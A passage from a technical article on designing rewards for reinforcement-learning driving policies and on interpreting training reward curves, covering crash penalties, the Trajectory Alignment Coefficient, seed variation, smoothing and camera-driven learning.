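Knox and colleagues suggest setting the acceptable crash rate by giving every outcome a monetary value. Government agencies already do this for deaths. The US Department of Transportation weighs small reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which it set at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth one dollar, the break-even rate would be one death per 11.6 million km. Discomfort, delay and harm to people outside the car would need prices too, perhaps based on what people would pay to avoid them.

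### Why designers keep the penalty small

A new policy crashes constantly. If the reward function subtracts 500 million points for every crash, the policy soon learns that staying still scores best, and a car that stays still never gets the practice it needs to drive better. The risk of getting stuck in this local optimum is the usual argument for mild penalties.

Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, so that driving earns more reward than not driving from the outset. Alternatively, the penalty can start small and grow as the policy improves, until it reaches the value that people want. The small penalty is then a temporary form of shaping, and it does not affect which policy is best once the full penalty applies.

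They also point out that no single mild crash penalty suits all of training. If the reward is 1,000 points per kilometre, a policy that crashes every 2 km will keep driving only if the penalty is below 2,000 points. Once the policy improves to one crash every 1,000 km, it would keep driving even with a penalty of nearly a million. If the penalty stays below 2,000, a crash cancels less than the improved policy earns in 2 km.

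The argument is reasonable, but Knox and colleagues left testing it to future work. Rare crashes are also hard to learn from. Jaeger and colleagues' run of 300 million steps, at 6 m/s and ten steps a second, covers at most 180,000 km. A policy ten times worse than the target of one crash per 500,000 km would crash only three or four times in that distance. The learner would therefore get very little information from a correct crash penalty late in training, which is a good reason to penalise near misses as well.

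### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Preference tests find individual mistakes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for how well a reward agrees with a person overall, which they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of drives, or judges them in pairs. The designer calculates the return of each drive, using the discount factor, and counts how often the two rankings agree:

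$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means every pair is reversed. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of rank correlation.

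In the driving example, a completed drive is worth 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of completing the drive and a 10% chance of crashing, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, whereas most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs and there are no ties, so the score is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, or (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The disagreement arises because the gamble's 90% chance of success exceeds the indifference point, p = 50/60, or about 83%, at which the gamble and staying parked would have equal expected returns.

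Multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient, provided the drives in each comparison start from the same situation or mix of situations.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. They used a small grid world, unrelated to driving, in which a simulated creature has to find food and water. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 episodes and chose the reward in each pair that fitted it better. The researchers had trained policies on all the rewards, so they knew which choice led to better results. On average, participants picked the better reward 65% of the time with only the formulas, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. They also rated their workload lower with this help, at about 2 instead of 3.2 on a seven-point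 scale.

The "expert" ranking, however, came from the task's own performance measure, not from a person. The researchers used the same measure to decide which reward was better, so the ranking was correct by construction. The study shows that people can use the score to choose between rewards in that setting.

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used the actual judgements of one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. In the study, 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. All of them could see the returns of the clips they were shown, and six could also see the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically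 significant, but its size is very uncertain with so few participants. The coefficient didn't save much work, as participants who had it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

The evidence from driving is less encouraging. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write racing rewards and the coefficient to discard the worst before training. A second model, which could process video, compared trained policies in pairs, and its choices served as the preferences. The coefficient needed about 100 of these comparisons to predict well above chance which of two rewards would produce the better policy. The main experiments collected at most 40, so the filter probably did little good. Even 100 may be too few, because those comparisons came from the same pool of 400 that the coefficient was then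 used to predict.

In the grid world, scores from 12 ranked episodes already correlated fairly well (0.83) with scores from 1,200. Twelve ranked episodes contain 66 pairs, so the two studies differ less in the number of comparisons than they first appear to. They also measured different things, and a score can be stable without predicting how a trained policy will race.

When ten people who knew the game judged pairs of races for speed, rule-following and sportsmanship, they agreed with each other only 79% of the time. A reward function that perfectly matched one person's judgments would still rank a fair number of pairs differently from the others.

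### Drives that nobody compared

All these tests depend on which drives people think to compare. Comparing a drive that waits at a green light with one that goes straight through would have exposed the flaw in the Roach reward, but a designer would have had to think of such pointless behaviour first. Jaeger and colleagues found the flaw by watching trained policies. Knox and colleagues' check for loopholes also starts from a trained policy. The designer spots bad behaviour, edits it out of the drive on paper, and sees whether the return goes down.

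Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking drives that differ widely, and took theirs from policies partly trained on different rewards. Using such policies should reveal more flaws than relying on imagination, but the test then requires some training.

The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight. In the four-option example, the one disagreement was about whether to risk a crash, but a disagreement about which of two safe drives was smoother would have produced the same 0.67. The coefficient doesn't measure how easy a reward is to learn from, either. Potential-based shaping can speed up training without changing the coefficient, so training may still fail with a reward that has a perfect score.

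In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) use an algorithm to choose the comparisons. The designer first lists measurable outcomes, such as trip time, cost and peak acceleration, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm then generates pairs of hypothetical trips, and the designer says which trip in each pair is better. Each pair is chosen so that the answer rules out roughly half of the remaining range of weights. The number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of outcomes. However, no question rechecks what earlier answers have settled, so a mistaken answer can permanently rule out the right weights without being detected.

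The algorithm can only vary the outcomes on the list. In Shi and Knox's example, peak acceleration or jerk is a proxy for collisions. A car that knocks down a pedestrian at low speed may hardly slow down, so the trip could look much like a safe one on that measure, whatever weights the questions produced.

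## How a training reward curve is made and what it shows

Once training starts, engineers usually look first at the training reward curve, which plots average return against the amount of training. Each point averages the returns from a set of drives. The curve depends on which drives are included and how the software processes them, so it can rise without any improvement in the driving, or stay level despite one.

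### From single drives to a plotted point

In the largest CARLA run by Jaeger and colleagues, which trained a policy with privileged input, each car drove 512 steps, or about 51 seconds, between updates. A one-kilometre route takes 167 seconds at 6 m/s, so the policy changes several times during a full drive, and the return at the end partly reflects driving by older versions of the policy.

Plotting software typically averages the drives that finished since the last point, or the most recent 100. Short drives finish first, which distorts the start of the curve. Suppose half of a policy's drives end in a crash after 200 steps with a return of 10, and the other half reach the goal after 1,600 steps with a return of 90. The true average is 50. If all the cars set off together and the first point is plotted after 512 steps, it includes only crashes and is at 10. The line then climbs towards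 50 without any learning. The same dip and recovery could follow any restart of all the simulators at once. Jaeger and colleagues had to restart everything whenever one of their more than 100 CARLA servers failed, which happened often.

The plotted return is also usually a plain sum of rewards, while the algorithm maximises the discounted sum. The two can have opposite signs. In the earlier example of a car that crashes at step 500, the plain return is −500 and the discounted return is about +93.

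### Exploration on or off

A policy in training takes some of its actions at random, and the reward curve normally includes the rewards from those actions. In *Comparative Study of Q-Learning and NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies*, Ishtiaq, Anees and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated car to follow a track using five distance readings. The share of random actions started at 80% and fell to 1% or less during training.

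A training reward curve can rise solely because the share of random actions falls. For example, suppose a policy has stopped learning and would never crash on its own, but one random action in a hundred causes a crash. Its chance of getting through a 500-step drive is about 2% when 80% of its actions are random, and about 95% when 1% are.

Exploration can also make the curve understate a policy's skill. PPO's entropy bonus keeps the policy somewhat random throughout training, so it may score lower than it would with exploration off. Engineers can avoid both problems by pausing training at intervals, switching exploration off and driving a fixed set of routes. They still have to choose which action replaces the random sample. Jaeger and colleagues tested the same trained models with two choices. The most probable action (the mode of the distribution) gave a driving score of 33 and a route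 completion of 90%, while the mean action gave 34 and 86%.

Sometimes the learner isn't the only driver. In *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) trained a policy to steer from the screen images of a racing game. During training, a separate network classified each situation as safe or unsafe, and a previously trained policy took over the steering in unsafe ones until the danger had passed. This reduced accidents, but any return recorded with the safety system on includes driving by both policies.

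### Routes, traffic and curricula

CarRacing generates a new random track for every episode, so neighbouring points on a curve come from different tracks. Averaging over more episodes reduces the resulting variation in reward, as does testing every version of the policy on the same tracks.

In CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues trained on one-kilometre computer-generated routes with up to 10 staged hazards each. Their benchmark routes are one to two kilometres long and have 5 to 21 hazards. The training return and the benchmark score therefore come from different routes, even for the same policy.

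The mix of traffic can also shift unintentionally. Some training software saves time by collecting data from whichever simulators are ready first. Jaeger and colleagues point out that in CARLA these are the simulators with fewer vehicles, so the data over-represents easy drives. They wrote their own collection method partly to avoid this.

A curriculum deliberately changes the mix of routes, starting with easy ones and moving to harder ones. This can make the reward curve fall even as the policy improves. Suppose a policy averages 80 points on easy routes and 40 on hard ones, and 90% of its routes are easy at first. Its average return is 76. Later, the policy averages ten points more on both kinds of route, but only 10% of its routes are easy, so its average return drops to 54.

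Jaeger and colleagues used a curriculum when they reproduced Think2Drive, a planner with privileged input that trains inside a learned model of the simulator. After 400,000 simulator steps on basic routes, they switched to routes with staged hazards and reinitialised the policy and the critic. If the return dropped at that point, the curve alone would not show whether the new routes or the reset had caused it. Separate lines for easy and hard routes would help, provided the policy drives both throughout training.

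### Episode length and time limits

Many driving rewards give points at every step, so a longer drive can have a higher return without being better. Under the Roach reward, for example, a car collects points at red lights.

Plotting episode length next to return helps readers interpret a reward curve. *Autonomous Racing using a Hybrid Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Samak, Samak and Kandhasamy, 2021) plots both for a racing policy that steered using its speed and 11 distance readings, with the throttle fixed. The task reward was a hundredth of the car's speed at each step, plus 1 point for each of 14 checkpoints, 10 points for a new best lap and −100 for a collision. Crashes at the first bend kept the early episodes short. The return jumped above 7,000 when the policy first completed a lap, and finished above 8,000. Checkpoints and a lap record add at most 24 points per lap,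 so nearly all of the return came from the speed term, which in effect adds up the distance covered.

A curve like this is useful for showing when the car stopped crashing early, but it is a poor guide to lap time. Samak and colleagues therefore timed the trained policy over ten laps and compared its times with those from 100 laps by ten people, who used a keyboard and had the same fixed throttle. The policy averaged 63.1 seconds per lap and the people averaged 64.6.

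Time limits affect the return too, so curves from versions of a task with different limits aren't comparable. In CarRacing, the limit is 1,000 frames, and a car that has visited 90% of the tiles by then scores 800. With a limit of 1,200 frames, the same car at the same pace would finish the lap at about frame 1,111 and score 889. A car stuck on the grass would lose another 20 points in the extra 200 frames.

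It helps to record why each episode ended. *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, part of the documentation for the MetaDrive driving simulator, lists termination and truncation as separate outputs, alongside the reward and a cost. In simulators that follow this convention, termination means that an event in the drive, such as a crash or reaching the goal, ended the episode, and truncation usually means that time ran out. If time-outs replace crashes while the average return stays the same, the driving has changed but the curve doesn't show it.

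### Smoothing and rescaling

Returns from single episodes are noisy, so nearly everyone smooths them. Ishtiaq and colleagues ran 30,000 training episodes on each track and plotted one average per 100 episodes, or 300 points per track. If the episodes are independent, averaging 100 of them makes the random variation ten times smaller. Averaging also makes short breakdowns hard to see. If a policy that normally scores 900 scores zero ten times in a row, a 100-episode average falls only to 810.

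Another common method, the exponential moving average, blends each new return x with the previous smoothed value m:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, x_t$$

With β = 0.99, the line takes 69 episodes to show half of a sudden change and 229 to show 90% of it. A quick improvement therefore looks gradual, and a collapse near the end of training may barely appear.

The most extreme smoothing averages all rewards since training began. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving Using Cognitive Driver Behavioral Models and Reinforcement Learning*, trained motorway policies on simulator data about nearby vehicles, and their algorithm estimates average reward this way. If their plotted curves use the same estimate, they would look smooth late in training almost regardless of what the car did. After 40,000 episodes, another 1,000 of the same length with zero reward would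 lower the average by only 2.4%.

Training software may also rescale the rewards to keep the size of the network's updates steady. A common method divides each reward by a running estimate of how widely returns vary. Suppose the average return rises from 20 to 100 while that estimate rises from 10 to 50. The rescaled return is 2 both times, so a plot of it would not show the fivefold improvement. Plotting the original rewards avoids this problem, even if the learner uses rescaled ones. Jaeger and colleagues rescaled advantages instead, which does not change the recorded rewards.

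Even without rescaling, the reward for the same driving can change during training. Samak and colleagues' bonus for a new best lap depends on the record so far, so a lap that earned 10 extra points early in training might earn none later. Ten points hardly matter in a return of 8,000, but a large bonus would distort the curve.

### Equal averages in CarRacing

Under CarRacing's rules, as Gymnasium documents them, the 732-frame lap described earlier takes 27% less time than a 1,000-frame lap, but its return is only 3% higher, at 926.8 against 900. A car that never moves scores about −100, so this improvement takes up less than 3% of the height of a typical plot. Most of the curve's rise comes from learning to get round the track at all, and the car can still be getting much faster when the curve looks flat near the top.

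Very different drives can also produce the same average score. Suppose one policy scores 930 in nine runs and 300 in the tenth, perhaps because it spun off after visiting 40% of the tiles and never got back on the track. Another policy is slow and visits 96.7% of the tiles in every run before the 1,000 frames run out. It scores 967 − 100 = 867 each time, which is also the first policy's average.

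| | Fast, with one failure | Slow and consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 867 | 867 |
| Median return | 930 | 867 |
| Worst return | 300 | 867 |
| Laps completed | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A fast policy that sometimes fails badly can have the same average return as a slow one that avoids bad failures but never finishes a lap. Which is better depends on the purpose. Plotting the return from every run would show the difference. In CarRacing, any score above 900 means a completed lap, so the share of runs scoring above 900 is also informative.

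### Variation between seeds

The seed determines the random numbers in a training run, which typically set the network's starting weights and affect its exploration. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce policies that drive very differently. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, which has privileged input, with five seeds for 10 million steps each and tested each policy three times. The driving score averaged 22, with a standard deviation across seeds, a measure of how far a single run typically lies from the average, of 14.

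The uncertainty in the average itself is smaller. For n runs with average x̄ and standard deviation s, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where t is a factor that allows for having few runs (2.78 for five). If many teams repeated the experiment and each calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. For Roach, the result is 22 ± 17, or roughly 5 to 39. Twenty seeds with the same spread would narrow it to about 15 to 29. But each run took 32 hours on one graphics processor, so 20 of them would keep it busy for almost four weeks.

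Testing the same policy again does not replace training with more seeds, because it gives no information about how a policy trained with another seed would perform. Treating the 15 tests as 15 separate runs would therefore give an interval that is too narrow, about 14 to 30.

The same method can give an interval for the difference between two training set-ups. The table shows these intervals for four of Jaeger and colleagues' comparisons, using Welch's version, which allows the two set-ups to have different spreads. All the policies had privileged input.

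| Change | Driving score before | Driving score after | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO settings from Atari video games instead of Roach's | 22 ± 14 | 33 ± 10 | −7 to 29 |
| Simple reward instead of Roach's, each at its better mini-batch size | 34 ± 7 | 38 ± 3 | −5 to 13 |
| Extra normalisation layers in the network | 40 ± 2 | 42 ± 4 | −3 to 7 |
| 300 million steps and larger mini-batches instead of 10 million steps | 31 ± 7 | 64 ± 2 | 24 to 42 |

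Only the last change clearly improved the driving score, even though its second figure comes from just three seeds. The first three may well be real improvements, but five seeds aren't enough to confirm them. The extra layers did clearly improve another measure, route completion, which rose from 84 ± 1 to 93 ± 2. The interval for that change is about 6 to 12 points. The settings from Atari also cut training time by ten hours, which was reason enough to adopt them.

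These intervals assume that results from different seeds roughly follow a bell curve. That is doubtful when some runs get stuck and others don't, as happened with Roach, where some seeds kept waiting at green lights until later in training than others. The bootstrap, which repeatedly draws samples from the runs, doesn't assume a bell curve, but with five runs its intervals tend to be too narrow. With so few runs, plotting each one as its own line is clearest.

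Plotting each run as a separate line also avoids a misleading average. If five runs each jump from 100 to 900 points at different times, their average climbs in five steps of 160 and looks like steady learning, although no run improved steadily.

Reporting only the best seed makes a method appear to improve when it hasn't changed. With an average of 22 and a standard deviation of 14, the best of five runs would score about 38 on average if the results followed a bell curve, which is as high as the average for Jaeger and colleagues' simple reward in the table.

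### How researchers have read their curves

Hilleli and El-Yaniv assumed that "better driving means higher accumulated average reward and vice versa." Their reward came from a network they had trained on game images that a person had labeled good or bad. In the motorway task, an image was good if the car was in the second lane from the right. The assumption is reasonable for lane position, provided the network reproduces the labels accurately. But a car that jerked the wheel while staying in its lane would probably lose little or no reward.

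In *Automated Driving Maneuvers under Interactive Environment based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chan and Li (2018) trained a policy to change lanes using the car's position and motion from a simulator. Their training curve levelled off, but each point was the return of one random vehicle, so they decided the curve wasn't enough evidence. They saved a frozen copy of the policy every 40,000 steps, ten in all, and ran about 100 lane-changing vehicles with each. The average return rose steadily from the earliest copy to the latest. They also compared a few vehicles under the first and last copies, and the vehicles turned more smoothly under the last.

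This test dealt with the noise, but it still measured return. The reward penalised abrupt turning and distance from the target lane. It had no term for collisions because separate hand-written rules handled the gaps between vehicles. The rising averages are therefore good evidence that lane changes became smoother and quicker, but they show very little about safety.

Li and colleagues wrote that their average rewards "all converge smoothly, suggesting the success of the RL procedures". They had trained one of their policies only among simulated drivers who never change lanes. Its collision rate was very low in that traffic but high in mixed traffic, where two cars sometimes moved into the same lane at once. Its reward curve could not have shown this problem, because the situation never came up in training. Li and colleagues found it by also running 10,000 test drives for each policy at each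 traffic density and counting the collisions.

Jaeger and colleagues (2025) compared their policies by driving score, route completion and collisions on fixed routes instead of by return. Testing several saved copies of a policy this way takes extra computing time but avoids most of the problems with exploration, curricula and smoothing.

### Rising curves and different rewards

A rising curve shows that training is making the policy collect more of the reward its designers wrote, provided that the curve plots unscaled returns, several seeds agree, and the routes, exploration and time limit stay the same throughout. Such a rise rules out many programming errors and allows a fair comparison of two learning algorithms on the same reward.

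A training reward curve can rise without the car driving better, or even driving. Ishtiaq and colleagues first rewarded their car for surviving without touching the edge of the track. The car learned to raise its score by staying where it was or circling its starting point, so they replaced the reward with one based on distance and checkpoints.

Curves for different rewards can't be compared, even if each return is converted to a share of its maximum, because the points measure different things. On the invented 300-metre drive from earlier, the car earned 620 points under the Roach reward and 85 under the CaRL reward. If it waited 20 seconds longer at the red light, its Roach return would rise to 820, while its undiscounted CaRL return would stay at 85.

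Li and colleagues plot four reward curves, each from a policy trained with a different combination of reward and traffic. Three policies had the same reward but trained in different traffic, while the fourth policy's reward also included a term for energy use. Li and colleagues attribute the highest curve partly to faster surrounding traffic, which let the car receive more reward for speed.

To compare policies trained on different rewards, researchers have to run them on the same routes and score them in the same way. Jaeger and colleagues used the driving score, which favours their own reward because they designed that reward to match it. It also helps to calculate each policy's return under both rewards. If one policy earns a higher return than the other under both, the choice of reward used for scoring can't explain its lead.

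## Learning from camera images

A policy that drives from camera images has to learn to recognize roads and cars while it learns to drive, often from the reward alone. This slows training and makes the training reward curve harder to interpret.

### One reward for perception and control

Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, trained policies for a full-sized car on images of 134 by 84 pixels. Each image contains 33,768 colour values, while the reward is one number per step. A policy trained purely on reward must learn from that number both to detect road edges and vehicles, in its early layers, and to steer, in its later layers.

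If a policy keeps hitting pedestrians, the network may be unable to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, or it may recognise pedestrians but not have learned to brake for them. Both faults lead to the same penalties and low return. One fault can also prolong the other. A car that can't steer never reaches a junction, so the network gets no practice at recognising traffic lights.

Engineers can look for the cause of a camera policy's low return by training a similar policy on privileged input. If the second policy's return is much higher, perception is probably the bottleneck. They can also freeze the camera policy's image layers and train a small extra network on them to estimate, say, the distance to the car ahead. If the estimates are poor, the control layers probably lack that information too.

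Learning both skills at once takes a lot of driving. *Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the camera-driven policy in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) needed about 50 million steps in several towns. At ten steps a second, that is about 58 days of driving.

### A van behind a lorry

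Simulators usually compute the reward from their own records, so it can depend on things that the camera image doesn't show. In CaRL's reward, for example, a comfort penalty lasts for 50 seconds after the car brakes too hard, but the image doesn't show whether that penalty is still in effect.

Hidden traffic is a more serious case. Suppose a car approaches a side road that a parked lorry hides from view. In 5% of episodes, a van pulls out from behind the lorry, too late for the car to stop unless it has already slowed down. Until then, the images are the same with or without the van. The table gives invented returns.

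| Behaviour | No van (95%) | Van (5%) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | −20 | 8.5 |
| Always slow down | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Slow down only for the van (privileged input) | 10 | 7 | 9.85 |

If the camera-driven policy can only keep its speed or slow down, it can't average more than 8.5 points, however long it trains. The penalty also looks random to the learner. A critic that correctly predicts the average of 8.5 is still off by 1.5 points on most drives and by 28.5 when the van appears. The return from keeping speed has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, over four times the difference between the two behaviours' average returns, so the learner needs many drives to find out which is better.

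Keeping speed gives the higher return but causes a crash once in every 20 drives. If the designers increase the crash penalty so that a crash gives a return of −200, keeping speed averages −0.5 and slowing down is better. The camera-driven policy's curve then levels off at 7 instead of 8.5, although the driving is safer, while the privileged policy still averages 9.85. A gap between the two curves can therefore come from sensible caution about what the camera can't see.

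The car could also creep forward until the camera can see past the lorry. If that earned 9 points without the van and 7 with it, the average would be 8.9, better than either simple behaviour. A privileged policy would gain nothing from learning this, because it already has the van's position.

Yang and colleagues found a related problem in CARLA when a car was leaving a parking space. The same action could earn opposite rewards in two consecutive images that looked almost identical. Their system included a network trained to predict what would happen next from camera images. When they also trained it to predict the reward, the policy's driving score on ten test routes fell from 83.5 to 46.6. When they added a prediction of whether the episode would continue, the score fell to 34.5.

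### Stacked frames and memory

A single image doesn't show how fast another car is moving. Designers can give the policy the last few images at once (stacked frames) or use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Either method can raise the highest return a policy can reach, if the earlier images contain the missing information. A policy with memory could slow down for a van that appeared in earlier images but is now hidden behind a lorry, but memory wouldn't help if the van had never been in view.

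The evidence that stacking frames helps in driving is mixed. *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios* (2020) reports success rates on two sets of test scenarios, averaged over three runs. With an overhead view, stacking frames raised a policy's success rate from 79% to 81% on one set and lowered it from 86% to 76% on the other. Individual runs varied by several points, so neither change is clear. Policies with camera input succeeded 77% and 89% of the time, close to the 79% and 86% for the overhead view without stacking, so camera input isn't always a large handicap.

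Osiński and colleagues trained policies with and without memory in a simulator with randomly varied steering response and delays, then compared them in a real car. They expected memory to help the policy work out how the car was responding. Neither policy drove well, but the one without memory did slightly better.

Memory and stacked frames also give the network more to learn. A learning curve that rises more slowly at first may still end higher, so early results are a poor basis for choosing between designs.

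### Separately trained image encoders

An image encoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers. If the encoder is trained separately from the reward, the policy has less to learn. Kendall and colleagues tried this in 2018, in the first experiment to train a full-sized car by deep reinforcement learning. The task was lane following, and the reward was forward speed. The encoder learned by compressing and reconstructing images, starting with images from five episodes of random driving.

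| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Interventions on the 250-metre road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | None | None | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | None | None | 11 |
| Trained from raw pixels | 35 | 299 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Trained with the encoder | 11 | 196 m | 15 min | 0 |

The encoder cut training time by more than half on the real road, though it had made little difference in the team's simulator, where the images were simpler. These are the best results for each method, from the same stretch of road used in training, and an episode ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h. The car learned to follow a lane from very little driving, but the team didn't test it on other roads or in traffic. Kendall and colleagues expected progress to slow as the car improved, because the safety driver would intervene less often and the learner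 would get less information.

Training perception first can also help with other kinds of image. In *Goal-constrained Sparse Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Driving* (2021), the policy received navigation views instead of camera images. Training the encoder before the policy raised success rates by a few percentage points compared with training both together.

An encoder trained to reconstruct images may discard details that matter for driving. A distant traffic light that covers 3 by 3 pixels makes up less than 0.1% of a 134-by-84 image, so a reconstruction can be nearly perfect without it. The policy then can't respond to the light, and its return levels off for a reason the reward curve doesn't show. *WorldRFT* (Yang, Lu and colleagues) likewise argues that learning to reconstruct scenes leads to worse planning. But a separate encoder lets engineers test perception on its own, for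 example by checking how often the light's colour can be recovered from the compressed image.

### Auxiliary losses in reconstructed streets

An auxiliary loss is a training target added to the main objective. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used several to train a camera-driven policy in reconstructions of real streets. They took 4,305 short recordings of risky, dense traffic and rebuilt each with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs and can draw it from new viewpoints. They trained the policy in 3,968 of these scenes and tested it in the other 337.

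The policy first learned to recognise lanes and vehicles from labels, then learned to imitate human drivers from 2,000 hours of recorded driving. In the final stage, Gao and colleagues froze most of the perception layers and alternated PPO updates with more imitation.

The reward consists entirely of penalties for hitting a moving object, hitting a fixed one, straying too far from the human driver's path and pointing too far from the path's direction. Any of these also ends the episode. The reward has no term for progress, and it measures distance to the nearest point on the human's path, so a car that stays still is penalized only if another vehicle hits it. The incentive to move presumably comes mostly from imitation, as it did partly for Lu and colleagues' policy.

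PPO alone adjusts the probability of the action the car took. The auxiliary losses also use the direction of the danger. After a collision with a vehicle ahead, for example, they make all slower actions more likely, including ones the car hasn't tried. The table compares collision ratios on the test scenes.

| Training method | Collision ratio |
|---|---|
| VADv2, an earlier policy trained by imitation | 0.270 |
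| RAD's policy, final stage with imitation only | 0.229 |
| Final stage with reinforcement learning only | 0.143 |
| Four reinforcement learning updates per imitation update | 0.089 |
| The same mix without auxiliary losses | 0.249 |

If each scene counts once, a collision rate of 0.089 is about 30 collisions in 337 scenes, compared with 91 for VADv2. Without the auxiliary losses, the mixed training did no better than imitation alone. These losses don't change how the return is calculated, but when they are used, a rising return curve doesn't show that PPO could have trained the policy without them.

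The other road users repeat their recorded movements and can't brake for the car. This could inflate the number of collisions, and it prevents the policy from learning how other drivers respond to the car.

### Rewards from a privileged world model

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after each action, so a policy can practise in its predictions instead of in the simulator. In *Raw2Drive*, Yang and colleagues trained two world models. The first model and a policy that learned from its predictions both received privileged input. The second model received images from cameras around the car and learned to match the first model's internal states.

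The camera-driven policy then practised in the second model. Because rewards were hard to predict from images, the privileged model simulated the same actions and supplied the reward. The resulting return is an estimate that could be wrong if the two models' predictions diverge. Without the matching between the models, the driving score on the ten test routes was zero.

The reward design came from Think2Drive, the privileged planner, and training took 64 GPU-days. The next table compares the two systems on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes with one difficult situation each.

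| Measure | Raw2Drive (camera) | Think2Drive (privileged) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 71.4 | 91.9 |
| Routes completed in time without violations | 50% | 85% |
| Success in emergency-braking situations | 60% | 90% |

Perception is a likely cause of much of this gap, since the reward design is the same. The camera-driven policy still did better than the imitation-trained policies in the comparison, whose best driving score was 64.2. Yang and colleagues report no separate collision rate. On much longer validation routes, the camera-driven policy scored 4.1, against 43.8 for Think2Drive. Yang and colleagues consider those routes a poor guide to general ability, because the test stops when a collision blocks the road and the policy never reaches the remaining situations.

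### Gigapixel and the privileged teacher

A camera-driven policy can copy a privileged teacher instead of learning from reward, as Roach's student did. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea on a much larger scale using Gigapixel, a simulator that draws very simple images, with blue boxes for vehicles, flat strips for lanes and small spheres for traffic lights. Gigapixel runs at about 50,000 agent steps (one step by one vehicle) per second on one graphics processor. At 512 by 512 pixels, its faster renderer is about 1,000 times as fast as that of HUGSIM, a simulator that uses Gaussian splatting.

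With images this quick to render, running and updating a large network becomes the slowest part of training. The teacher, a small network with privileged input, completed 25 billion steps of PPO in 24 hours on eight processors. The camera-driven student took 36 hours on eight processors to complete 150 million. At that pace, 25 billion steps would take about 250 days, although simulating the teacher took up part of the student's training time. Rowe and colleagues therefore judged that direct reinforcement learning from pixels would require too much computation for a large network.

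Copies of the policy drive all the vehicles in a scene, which is called self-play. The student's training repeats three steps:

1. The student drives each vehicle using images from that vehicle's viewpoint.
2. The software copies the scene, and the teacher drives every vehicle in the copy for four seconds.
3. Training moves the student's planned path for each vehicle closer to the teacher's.

This is a form of DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which a student learns from an expert's response to situations the student got into. This reduces the distribution shift that affects ordinary imitation. Early in training the teacher does most of the driving, and its share falls to zero over the first 125 million steps.

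Rowe and colleagues compared this method with direct reinforcement learning on a small camera-driven network. Their score was the completion rate minus the rates of collisions and leaving the road. The student passed a score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than direct reinforcement learning. That ratio appears to leave out the teacher's 25 billion steps, though one teacher can train many students. The ratio could also differ for a larger network.

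#### What the student copies

The student is trained to agree with the teacher, so its training curve can show almost perfect agreement even if the teacher drives badly. The weights for collisions, comfort, progress and other terms in the teacher's reward vary during training so that one policy learns several driving styles. Rowe and colleagues selected a careful style for testing, but its weight for speeding is zero. The simulator also bases its speed limit on the fastest speed in the human recording plus a margin, instead of the posted limit. If the teacher learned to exceed the legal limit, the student would learn to do the same.

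The training software discards teacher paths that include a collision or leave the road, so the student doesn't copy those directly. It has no similar filter for speeding or unnecessary waiting.

Copying also causes trouble when the teacher can see more than the student. In the lorry example, a privileged teacher keeps its speed in 95% of episodes and slows down in the other 5%, but the student sees the same images in all of them. One version of the student minimises the average absolute difference from the teacher's path, so its best single answer is the median, which here means keeping speed. The student would then hit the van however large the crash penalty in the teacher's reward, whereas a policy trained directly on the reward would slow down if the penalty were large enough. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the student may be unable to recover the right action when something blocks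 its view.

#### Results on real images

To use the student with real cameras, Rowe and colleagues retrained its perception layers on pairs of real and simulated images of the same scenes, keeping the planning layers frozen. They then compared the student with two versions of the same network, DrivoR, trained to imitate human driving. One version plans a single path, and the other chooses among 64.

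| Test | Version | Human imitation | Gigapixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUGSIM | Single path | 20.7 | 33.2 |
| HUGSIM | 64 paths | 35.7 | 38.5 |
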